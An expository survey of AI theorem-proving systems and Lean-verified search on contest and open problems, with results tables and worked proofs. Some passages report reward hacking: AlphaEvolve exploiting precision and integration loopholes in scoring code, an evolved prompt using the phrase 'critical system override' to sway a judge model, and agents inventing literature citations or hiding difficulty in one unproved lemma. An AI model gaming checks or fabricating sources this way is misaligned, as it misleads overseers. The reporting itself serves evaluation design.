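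The argument for unfaithful practice statements is based on the design and may have a weak point. When a statement has contradictory hypotheses, the prover earns reward by finding the contradiction. This is a valid technique, but a prover that is good at it will be quicker to exploit the same flaw in a target statement. *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's paper on its prover of the same name, describes a more cautious approach. Harmonic also trained on automatically translated statements, but it kept only proofs that passed a nontriviality test. Where an informal proof was available, a model judge also removed formal proofs that did not match it.

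Aristotle can also disprove goals. At any state with a single goal, its search can switch to the negation and use part of its budget trying to prove it. Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook, and it found counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written. Such disproofs can help people who write formal statements find errors in them.

### Training on variants of one problem

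AlphaProof cannot solve some problems no matter how long it searches. For each of these, the researchers repeat the reinforcement learning on a new list of problems built around that target, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning.

The list consists of variants of the target. Gemini writes them after being given examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants, which illustrate methods such as simplifying the problem, generalizing it, or guessing a useful lemma. If the target is to find all real numbers with some property, a variant might cover only whole numbers. A separate program makes small, systematic changes to hypotheses and goals. The process repeats for up to 15 rounds, building on promising variants each time, and produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

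A copy of the trained network then practises on the variants and the target together, under the same rules as before. Learning from a proof of a simple variant can enable the network to prove a harder one, and eventually it may prove the target. The variants don't have to be true, interesting or faithful to an intended claim, because only the target has to match one.

### What the training achieved

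Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that people had translated into Lean. The first was a corrected version of miniF2F, because the original contained some false statements and some with contradictory hypotheses. The second had 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, and the third had 189 Putnam problems that they had kept out of training. The compute budgets in the table are averages per problem.

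| Method and budget | miniF2F test | Past IMO problems | Putnam test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The strongest earlier result listed for the same Putnam problems was 5.3%, from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. AlphaProof beat it with the smallest budget in the table.

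The learning curves are better evidence about the reward than the final scores. When reinforcement learning began, the network could only imitate the human proofs in Mathlib. Its results on all three sets then rose throughout training, although it received no new human proofs. The network also came to need less search. Its final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations, a level that early versions did not reach with far more. So training on Lean's verdicts improved the network's choice of tactics in general, including on problems outside the training list.

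The last row of the table took about 129,000 TPU-days, at 500 for each of the 258 IMO problems, which is more than the whole main training run. Raising the budget from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem solved about 11 more problems, or roughly 10,000 additional TPU-days for each one. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the IMO problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, where the translator also performed worst.

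### The 2024 olympiad

The researchers froze AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 IMO, then tested it on the new problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5, about a snail crossing a grid with hidden monsters, was awkward to express, and they did not finish translating it on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator got problems 1, 2 and 6 right. AlphaProof went on to solve only these three, using the experts' translations.

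Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all real numbers α with a certain property. The Lean version of such a problem sets the set of all such α equal to a blank, which the solver fills in. A solver could fill the blank by repeating the description of the set, which makes the equation true by definition but doesn't answer the problem, so someone has to check that the answer is explicit.

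Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem, always including the correct one, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones in ten-minute searches. It eliminated 99% of them for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

AlphaProof then proved problems 1, 2 and 6, after two to three days of training on variants of each problem. Only five human contestants solved problem 6. The two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5, remained unsolved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

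Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours, so AlphaProof did not match a silver medallist under contest conditions. It was still the first AI system to reach a medal-level score. Lean checked the proofs, so there was no doubt that they were valid, and because humans had translated the problems into Lean, there was little doubt about what the proofs established.

### Provers after AlphaProof

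Harmonic's Aristotle soon beat that score, with machine-checked solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal result. Harmonic again translated the problem statements by hand. Aristotle's tree search is much like AlphaProof's and uses a model with more than 200 billion parameters. Aristotle adds an outer loop in which a model writes an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas and translates these into Lean. The search tries to prove the lemmas, and the model revises the list based on which ones were proved. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle also retrains on its own attempts at a problem, but it uses lemmas from this loop instead of a large set of generated variants.

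*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a prover with a simpler reward: 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof and −1 otherwise. The model works one lemma at a time. It can search Mathlib, run Python and reuse any lemma that Lean has accepted. During training, its success rate rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. The full system proved 87.9% of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, the source of AlphaProof's Putnam test. ByteDance compares this with AlphaProof's 56.1%, but that figure covers only the 189 problems in AlphaProof's test set.

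Seed-Prover 1.5 trains with exact fitness for finished proofs and a mixture of exact and judged fitness for proof sketches. A second model turns informal proofs into these sketches, which Lean cannot fully assess while their lemmas are unproved. ByteDance therefore rewards a sketch only if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and a language model gives it a score of at least 0.7. A sketch is rejected immediately if the language model judges any of its lemmas false.

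### Contest problems and research problems

These experiments show that a prover can improve greatly by learning from Lean's checks of its own attempts. They do not measure how much of the improvement comes from the exactness of the reward, because none of them also trains the same prover on the same problems with a judge's score. Exactness was not necessary for a high contest score, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reached gold level at the 2025 IMO with systems that wrote proofs in ordinary language, which people then graded.

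Research differs from contests in ways that more training on contest problems may not address. A contest problem has a known solution, a short statement, and concepts that are mostly in Mathlib already. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof works within a fixed library of concepts, while research often has to create new ones. The reward does not favour useful definitions or interesting questions. In the 2024 chat thread, Kevin Buzzard thought that the IMO result had little bearing on research, partly because the important conjectures in his own area could not yet even be stated in Lean. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, disagreed, arguing that mathematicians often need to know whether a small lemma is true before they invest in a larger argument, and that a reliable "yes" would help even if nobody could read the proof. AlphaProof was later used in a similar way, as a tool within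 a larger agent.

*LeanMarathon* (2026) tested Aristotle on two research papers, giving it their source text and the Lean statements to prove, so it did not have to discover the arguments. After more than 40 hours on the first paper, Aristotle produced 751 lines with two uses of `sorry`, both at the deepest steps. After more than 24 hours on the second, it produced a single theorem whose proof was `sorry`. LeanMarathon, a system built for long formalizations, completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. The comparison covers only two papers and comes from LeanMarathon's developers, but it suggests that the difficulty lay in organizing a long proof and that contest results do not predict this ability well.

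ByteDance also tried Seed-Prover 1.5 on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which were open for decades. The company lists 15 that the system solved and describes them as relatively simple. It left out other cases in which the system proved a trivial or simplified version of the problem because the Lean statement was wrong. Lean verified those proofs too, and they would have been acceptable practice in training, but they did not answer Erdős's questions.

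## Search experiments on open problems with Lean as the final test

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system in which language models search for proofs of open problems, and only a proof that Lean accepts counts as a success. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved 9 of 353 formal statements of problems posed by Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The paper also compares four versions of the system, from a plain loop of edits and error messages to an evolutionary search guided by model judges. All four use the same exact test at the end, so the comparison gives some evidence of what judged fitness adds before that point.

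### The locked statement

The system starts from a Lean file that contains the statement, the definitions it needs, and `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the agent may change. For Erdős problem 125 the file looks roughly like this, with the two sets abbreviated as S₃ and S₄:

```lean
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- (new lemmas and definitions)
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem target :
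    answer(
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
      default
      -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    ) ↔ 0 < (S₃ + S₄).lowerDensity := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

S₃ is the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and S₄ is the corresponding set for base 4. The set S₃ + S₄ consists of every sum of a number from S₃ and a number from S₄. The problem is whether this set has positive lower density. If its lower density is zero, the share of numbers up to N that belong to it comes arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily large values of N.

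The agent can write lemmas, definitions and proof steps between the block markers. It can write only an expression between the value markers, in this case the answer to the question. It then has to prove that the density is positive if it answered `True`, or the opposite if it answered `False`. It can't change the rest of the statement. An answer that only restates the question doesn't count, as with the blanks in the olympiad problems.

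When a sketch has no `sorry` left, a validator compiles it and checks that the agent has not changed the statement. The check uses SafeVerify, a tool similar to comparator.

### Four agents

The basic agent, A, consists of subagents that share nothing with each other. Each one runs the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro in a series of episodes. Within an episode, the model reasons, edits the file with a search-and-replace tool, and gets Lean's response after each turn. If the file doesn't compile, the next turn's input includes the error message.

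If an episode ends with some steps still unproved, the model adds a comment to the file on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from that file. The file is the subagent's only memory between episodes. A file that doesn't compile at the end of the episode is lost. To discourage the model from giving up, the prompt includes the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

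Agent B can also call AlphaProof, in its tree-search mode, which uses less compute, to work on the gaps in a sketch. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. A proof goes directly into the file. If AlphaProof returns a disproof, the model learns that one of its lemmas is false, which is exact information about an unfinished proof.

Agent C has no AlphaProof but adds an evolutionary search modelled on AlphaEvolve. Its subagents take sketches from a shared population and put improved ones back. Agent D, the "full-featured" agent, has both AlphaProof and the evolutionary search. Tsoukalas and colleagues used this agent to look for new results.

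### How model judges choose the next sketch

Lean's yes-or-no verdict can't rank unfinished proofs, so agents C and D use a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank seven sketches at a time from best to worst. Each ranking gives 21 pairwise comparisons.

The researchers gave these raters three criteria, in order of importance: whether the strategy could extend to the full theorem, how well the sketch divides the problem, and whether the logic is correct. Raters should accept a `sorry` on a routine step but penalize one that covers the central idea, and should not mark a sketch down just because AlphaProof failed to fill its gaps.

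A statistical model then turns the rankings into a positive number s for each sketch, its estimated strength. In this model, the chance that a sketch comes first in a match is its strength divided by the total strength of all the sketches in the match. The system converts the average estimate of s to the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use:

Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀(s).

A sketch with strength 1 has a rating of 1200, and one that is ten times as strong has 1600.

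If the search always built on the top-rated sketch, one mistaken ranking could trap it. So it chooses among the 64 highest-rated sketches with P-UCB, a rule whose general form also guides AlphaProof's choice of tactics:

Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1).

Here Q reflects the rating, p is a weight fixed in advance, n is the number of times this sketch has been used, N is the total for all sketches, and c is 0.2. The second term again gives a bonus to rarely used sketches.

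Suppose the population has only three sketches. Their ratings in the table come from the published example for problem 125, and the counts are invented. For this illustration, Q is a sketch's chance of beating one rated 1500, and p is 1/3 for each sketch. The counts add up to 16, so √N is 4 and the bonus is 0.27/(n + 1).

| Sketch | Elo | Strength s | Times used | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
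| X | 1520 | 6.3 | 12 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Y | 1505 | 5.8 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Z | 1480 | 5.0 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

The search picks Y because it has used Y only once, even though the raters prefer X. If the ratings stayed the same, it would pick Y five times in a row before returning to X. The model that writes the next version also receives earlier attempts with their ratings, so the ratings influence both the choice of parent and the prover's input.

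### How the agent solved problem 125

In the published example, the prover decided after about five minutes that the answer should be `False`. It wrote a sketch with four lemmas and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved three in ten minutes. The fourth lemma, that the lower density of S₃ + S₄ is zero, was the original problem restated.

The prover assessed this lemma as too big and split it. One new lemma was that some power of 3 is very close to some power of 4, and another was about the sums at that scale. After further edits, AlphaProof proved all six remaining goals in less than three minutes.

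In the finished argument, we choose k and m so that 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ are nearly equal, and call the smaller one M. We then split off the last k base-3 digits of each number in S₃ and the last m base-4 digits of each number in S₄. Every sum now has the form M × y + c, where y is a smaller member of S₃ + S₄ and c is a remainder.

The cut-off digits contribute at most about M/2 from S₃ and M/3 from S₄, so c can take only about 5M/6 values instead of M. Therefore, the share of numbers up to M × N that belong to the set is at most about 5/6 of the share up to N. Each repetition at a larger scale multiplies the share by at most about 5/6, so the share tends to zero.

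### The nine Erdős problems

Tsoukalas and colleagues used every Erdős statement that *Formal Conjectures contained* in early February 2026. There were 353, drawn from a website that lists over 1,200 problems. This avoids the common practice of reporting successes without the number of attempts, but the sample still leans toward problems that volunteers found easy to state in Lean.

Agent D could use up to 3,000 episodes on each statement. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement expressed the original problem. In two cases, the meaning of "density" in the original wording first had to be made precise. The nine successes are 2.5% of the statements attempted. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems for a few hundred* compares this rate with Terence Tao's estimate that AI succeeds on one or two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the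 easier ones.

The nine results belong to seven numbered problems, because two of the problems have two parts each on the list. Three results show the range of difficulty:

- **Problem 12** dates from 1970. It asks for an infinite set of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members, and which still contains many numbers. The agent solved two of its three parts, and several mathematicians had published partial results on them. After the solutions appeared, readers noticed that a small change to a construction in the 1970 paper would also have worked.
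- **Problem 846** is about points in the plane with no three on a line. An internal OpenAI model found the same result independently, and it also follows from an argument that three mathematicians had already published.
- **Problem 26** appears on the list in a more general form that Erdős never asked about. The original question had a simple known counterexample.

The proof for problem 138 is only a paragraph long. Let W(k) be the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of one colour. The agent proved that W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k, so the gap between consecutive values of W grows without limit.

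The construction starts with a colouring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers that has no evenly spaced set of k numbers in a single colour. It then adds k more numbers, colouring each one red unless that would complete a red set of k + 1, in which case it is blue. This could fail only if a red set with step r and a blue set with step b both led to the same next number. Going back b steps in the red set and r steps in the blue set would then reach the same number, which would have to be both red and blue, and that is impossible.

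These were open questions, but few seem to have been among the hardest. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, later chose 68 of the most difficult and interesting open Erdős problems for a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. All 68 were open in August 2026, and Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre.

Each success cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes the 344 failures, and Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the solvable problems was itself a large expense.

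### The 44 integer sequences

The second set came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which mathematicians use to look up sequences and their properties. The researchers began with 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not trivial, not famous, and suitable for automated proof. Eight dropped out after a change in the Lean version.

A Gemini-based agent also wrote the formal statements, so this experiment was more exposed to translation errors than the Erdős one. To catch such errors, the prover first had to prove test lemmas about the first few terms of each sequence. For example, if the encyclopedia lists a sequence as 1, 2, 5, 14 and the Lean definition produces 1, 1, 2, 5, the test fails.

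Such tests check the definition of the sequence but can't detect a mistake in the conjecture itself, such as "for some prime" in place of "for every prime". People therefore reviewed the results by hand and found that 44 conjectures (9%) were correctly stated and previously unproved.

According to *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark built on the same 492 statements, the public repository contains 38 of the 44 proofs, and the developers estimate that a solved conjecture cost about $10 on average and about $50 in the hardest cases. Most of the conjectures had probably attracted little attention, since for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references or links. One prolific author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. So the 44 results show that the system can produce new theorems cheaply, but they're weaker evidence that it can solve problems that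 mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

### Results with mathematicians

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried agent D on eight problems from current research in algebraic geometry. Four were open, and the agent solved two of those. For one, which had been open for about 15 years, it proved that sequences measuring the size of certain algebraic objects are log-concave, which means that the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours.

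It also proved a conjecture about graphs that the computer program Graffiti generated in 1996. Other results include a convergence rate in optimization and part of the solution to a problem on Ben Green's list of 100 open problems.

People did more in these projects than in the Erdős sweep. Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to use the system, found suitable problems, checked the solutions and helped write them up in ordinary language, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. The mathematicians reported that failed attempts were useful too, because Lean had already checked the finished parts of a sketch and they could concentrate on the gaps.

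### What the more complex agents added

After the sweep, the researchers ran all four agents repeatedly on the nine solved problems. Agents C and D made ten attempts at each problem, using ten subagents per attempt. For agents A and B, the researchers ran 100 subagents and sorted them into groups, counting a group as successful if any member found a proof. With groups of ten, every column of the table shows results for the same number of subagents.

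| Problem | A: basic | B: with AlphaProof | C: with evolution | D: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
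| Average | 88% | 89% | 69% | 80% |

The basic agent solved all nine problems, which surprised the researchers. When they planned the sweep, simple loops had done poorly on contest problems. They think better language models have changed this.

Agent D's proofs cost two to five times less than the simpler agents' on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on the others. These costs leave out AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem, but including it would not change the ranking by more than the margin of error. They also cover only successful searches, so an agent that often fails looks cheaper than it is.

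Agent C, which relied on model judges without AlphaProof, did worst. It never solved problem 125, and it didn't beat ten subagents working alone on any problem. This doesn't prove that the ratings were useless, because agent C differs from agent A both in having subagents share sketches and in using judges to choose which ones. With only ten attempts per problem, chance could also have affected the results a lot. But agent D's success on problem 125 can't be due to the judges alone. That success seems to require both the population and AlphaProof, so that the search can reuse partial results and determine which lemmas are true.

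Another test supports this view of the population as a way to coordinate. When agent D had only one subagent, which took its sketches from the population instead of continuing its own work, it did worse than the basic agent. Compared with ten subagents, three or six were more efficient on the easier problems but no better on the hardest.

The choice of problems favours agent D, because the list includes only problems that agent D solved during the sweep. The comparison does not show whether the basic agent could have solved any of the other 344. The results for problem 152 also suggest that luck played a part in the sweep, since agent D solved it then but in only 10% of later attempts. Agent D probably missed several problems of that kind for every one it solved, so a second sweep might well have found more proofs.

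AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, with about 64 TPU-hours for each. The basic agent also solved none when the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although each had 100 subagents and 24 hours. Adding AlphaProof to the version with 3.0 Flash didn't help. Lean checked the work of all these systems in the same way, so the difference came from the quality of the proposals. Gemini 3.0 Flash also rated the sketches in agents C and D, so the judge was a much weaker prover than the model whose work it judged.

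### What the judges preferred

To learn why the search usually failed, Tsoukalas and colleagues read the highest-Elo sketches from a random sample of unsolved problems and found two common faults.

Many sketches put the entire difficulty into one `sorry`. They proved the theorem from an unproved helper lemma that restated it in slightly different words. Suppose the target is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A sketch could define a few sets, prove some easy facts about them, and leave one lemma unproved: "for every n above 1, some prime p below 2n makes 2n − p prime". Nearly every line would be complete, but the problem would be as hard as before.

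The provers had instructions not to do this, and the raters had instructions to penalize it, but neither measure was enough to prevent it. The successful run on problem 125 began with the same fault, but when AlphaProof failed to prove the large lemma, the prover divided it into parts that AlphaProof could prove.

In other top sketches, the agent marked the unproved lemmas `sorry` and wrote that they were established in the literature. When the researchers looked for these results, they found that the agent had invented them.

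Selection by a judge would be expected to produce both faults. A sketch with one remaining gap looks nearly finished, a confident citation looks like knowledge, and a rater who cannot prove the lemma has little else to judge by. In the formula S = Q + E, these sketches scored high because E was large, and the search then used them as parents. However, the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often the ratings guided the search well.

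None of these sketches could pass as a finished proof, because each still contained `sorry`. The judges' mistakes used up part of the 3,000 episodes but added no false results to the list of nine. An invented lemma is more dangerous in a proof written in ordinary language, where a reader may accept the citation.

### Simpler searches with better tools

Two later studies tested whether agent D's complexity was worthwhile. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover of the same name that runs a single loop without a population, raters or AlphaProof. It differs from the basic agent mainly in its tools, which let the model search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code. After a set number of turns or a failed submission, a second model call summarizes the work so far for the next round.

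They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model as AlphaProof Nexus, on six of the nine Erdős problems. On the five problems that every system solved at least once, the results were:

| System | Solve rate | Mean cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic agent A, groups of three | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full agent D, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

Counting failed searches raises the figure for h1 to $138. The figure for AlphaProof Nexus cannot be corrected in the same way because Tsoukalas and colleagues did not publish the cost of its failures.

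h1 failed all 16 attempts at the sixth problem, 125. Each attempt ended when Lean timed out, so the cause may be the software around the model rather than the model's mathematics. With this problem included, h1's attempts succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 72% for agent D's. The evidence for the complex agent now comes largely from one hard problem.

h1 still relies on judgement, because its summaries are a model's opinion of what happened. Moalla and colleagues saw the summarizing model present unproved claims as facts and repeat the prover's claim that a problem was too hard, after which the prover tended to stop. They rewrote the instructions so that the summary records only the obstacle the prover met and attributes unproved claims to the prover. With these instructions and a longer prompt for the prover, one attempt did better than six with one-line versions, at the same limit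 of $150 per attempt.

With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also settled 8 of 236 open targets (3.4%) from *Formal Conjectures*. Two of the eight needed corrections to their statements first.

Adamczewski's comparison uses all 492 sequence conjectures and an even simpler loop, which gives the model a command line, a text editor and a tool that shows the remaining budget. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, by proving either the conjecture or its negation. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The average cost per success was between $6 and $10, similar to that of AlphaProof Nexus. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent raised the success rate.

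The gap between 147 and 44 overstates the advantage of a simple loop. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the model in AlphaProof Nexus, so part of the gain must come from the models. People also reviewed the 44 statements by hand, while Adamczewski did not check the 147 and expects some are misformalized. Even if 5% of the 492 statements were wrong and Claude had resolved every one of those, removing them would subtract only about 25 successes and leave 122, nearly three times the earlier total.

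## Search experiments that combine a numerical score with a Lean proof

AlphaProof Nexus needed model judges to rank unfinished proofs. AlphaEvolve scores each candidate with ordinary code, so it doesn't need judges, but the score is only as reliable as the code. Several experiments try to combine a score that changes gradually with a proof that the score is right.

### Results and loopholes on 67 problems

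AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of its 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 non-overlapping unit spheres so that they all touch a central one, one more than the previous record. On a 64 × 64 grid, given some hints about symmetry, it found 112 points of which no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had searched for months and found a set of only 110.

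The search also exposed faults in the scoring code. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Terence Tao explains in his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that the first version of the code treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the points in almost the same place.

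If the code ignores differences below 10⁻⁹, eight points in two clusters of four, each less than 10⁻⁹ across, pass the test, because every point is almost equally far from all four points in the other cluster. Georgiev and colleagues later rescaled every polygon to the same diameter and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the points together increased the measured error. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex has four.

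Other loopholes came from approximating a curve or an integral. In one problem, the code estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve proposed very irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because the estimates were wrong. Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a graph can have for each density of edges. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 points, the code joined them with straight lines, and a smaller area below the lines meant a better score. The true curve bulges above such lines in places, so AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off the bulges and scored better than the proved optimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with proven bounds between neighbouring points, and the search converged on the correct curve.

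When the scoring loop included a language model, evolved programs could sway it with prompts. In one logic puzzle, the program had to send questions to a cheaper model. Readers of Tao's post noticed that the program's winning prompt contained the phrase "critical system override" and an order to tell the truth.

### What exact arithmetic can and cannot fix

Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic to guard against numerical errors. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds √2 and doesn't track the error. Interval arithmetic keeps two bounds, say 1.41421 and 1.41422, and carries them through every operation, so the true answer always lies between the final bounds. It can prove that √2 is less than 1.415 or that two distances differ, but it can't prove that two distances are equal, because different numbers can have overlapping intervals.

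Checking an equality exactly requires whole numbers, fractions or an additional theorem. For a problem about points lying on lines, the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which made the test exact but excluded some configurations. For the problem about touching spheres, they reduced the total overlap to less than about 10⁻²⁰, then used a mathematical argument to show that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

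Where uncertainty remains, the code can assume the worst case. In one problem, the goal was to find the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns. The code counted only the parts of the solid that provably stay inside the corridor throughout the journey. This gave AlphaEvolve's best solid a guaranteed volume of 1.81, though the researchers estimate its actual volume is 1.84. Both figures are higher than the volumes of the earlier candidates, about 1.74 and 1.77.

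Exact arithmetic on a few cases can't establish a claim about infinitely many. In a problem about sums and products of numbers modulo a prime p, AlphaEvolve's sets were slightly smaller than the size N^(3/2) that simpler constructions give. The researchers concluded that this advantage appeared only because N was small, even with p around a billion, and would disappear for larger N. Ruling out this kind of error requires a proof of the general claim.

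### From a Kakeya construction to a Lean proof

Georgiev and colleagues combined a numerical score with a Lean proof for one construction, a Kakeya set. Each point in the space has d coordinates, which are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic that wraps around at the prime p, so the space has pᵈ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible.

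AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such a set for any suitable prime, and the evaluator averaged the sizes of the sets, suitably scaled, over many primes. In three dimensions, one program produced sets with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. For p = 13, this is 697 of the 2,197 points. The two leading terms were already known, so the improvement is only in the small remainder.

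| Claim | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The sets are small for the tested primes | AlphaEvolve | Scoring code |
| The size formula holds for every suitable prime in three dimensions | Informal proof by Deep Think, a Google reasoning model | Comparison with computed sizes, then Lean |
| The size estimates hold in four and five dimensions | Informal proofs by Deep Think | The researchers, by hand |

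AlphaProof was able to translate the three-dimensional proof into Lean because the proof was long but elementary counting and Mathlib already contained everything it needed. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. That proof also gave an estimate instead of an exact formula, so the researchers could not test it against computed sizes either. They later found that a published paper already contained essentially the same four-dimensional construction.

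Lean entered this pipeline only after the search had finished. It made one result certain but had no effect on which programs AlphaEvolve kept.

### A proved bound as the score

A search can use Lean earlier if each candidate is a proof of a numerical bound. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, explain this with Archimedes' method of approximating π. A regular polygon with 2ⁿ⁺² sides inside a circle of radius 1 has half-perimeter Pₙ, which is slightly less than π. The theorem to improve is

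π − Pₙ < κ/4ⁿ for every n,

and a smaller κ is better. If sin x > x − x³/c for the relevant values of x, and π is at most B, then the theorem holds with κ = B³/(16c). Mathlib supplies c = 4 and B = 4, which give κ = 64/64 = 1. Proving the sharper inequality with c = 6 lowers κ to 64/96, or 2/3.

Like the number of edges in the earlier graph problem, κ is a graded and exact score. Candidates differ only in their value of κ and their proof, so people can review the theorem statement once for the whole search. The wording still matters, because if the theorem covered only one n instead of every n, a search could get a top score by computing the perimeter of one polygon to many decimal places.

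### A step-size schedule and its proof

AlphaProof Nexus used a related design for an open question in optimization. In some machine-learning problems, one player chooses x to minimize a quantity L(x, y) while another chooses y to maximize it. The simplest method, gradient descent-ascent, repeatedly adjusts x slightly to lower L and y slightly to raise it. This fails even for L = xy. With step size 0.1, each step moves (x, y) to (x − 0.1y, y + 0.1x), which increases x² + y² by exactly 1%, so the point spirals away from the solution at (0, 0).

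Anchoring adds a pull back toward the starting point z₀. If z stands for the pair (x, y), the rule is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − αₜG(zₜ) + βₜ(z₀ − zₜ).

G contains the slopes of L in the x and y directions, with the sign reversed for y, and is zero at a solution. The schedule sets the strength of the step, αₜ, and of the pull, βₜ, at time t. In 2019, Ernest Ryu and colleagues proved that with αₜ proportional to 1/(t + 1)ᵖ, for p between 1/2 and 1, the squared size of G falls at least as fast as 1/t^(2−2p). For p = 0.6 this is 1/t^0.8. Their proof did not cover p = 1/2, which would correspond to a rate of 1/t, and the true rate might have been slower by a logarithmic factor.

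Tsoukalas and colleagues marked the schedule in the Lean file as a value that the agent could change, so it searched for a schedule and a convergence proof together. It found

αₜ = 1/(K√(t + γ)) and βₜ = γ/(t + γ),

where K limits how quickly G changes and γ is any number that is at least 2. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, give the proof in ordinary language.

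It first shows that the points never get further from a solution than √12 times the initial distance. They therefore stay within some fixed distance D of z₀. The second step is about dₜ, the distance between zₜ and zₜ₊₁, which satisfies

dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1.15/(t + 1 + γ)) dₜ + γD/(t + γ)².

It follows that dₜ ≤ E/(t + γ) for some constant E. The argument avoids the unwanted logarithm because 1.15 is greater than 1; with exactly 1, the logarithm would remain.

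The last step rearranges the update rule:

G(zₜ) = (zₜ − zₜ₊₁)/αₜ + (βₜ/αₜ)(z₀ − zₜ).

Since 1/αₜ = K√(t + γ), the first term is at most KE/√(t + γ) and the second at most KγD/√(t + γ). Squaring their sum gives a bound of the form C/t, the rate in question.

The question fixed the target rate at 1/t, so the Lean check was still pass or fail. A graded version would score each schedule by the fastest rate the search could prove for it.

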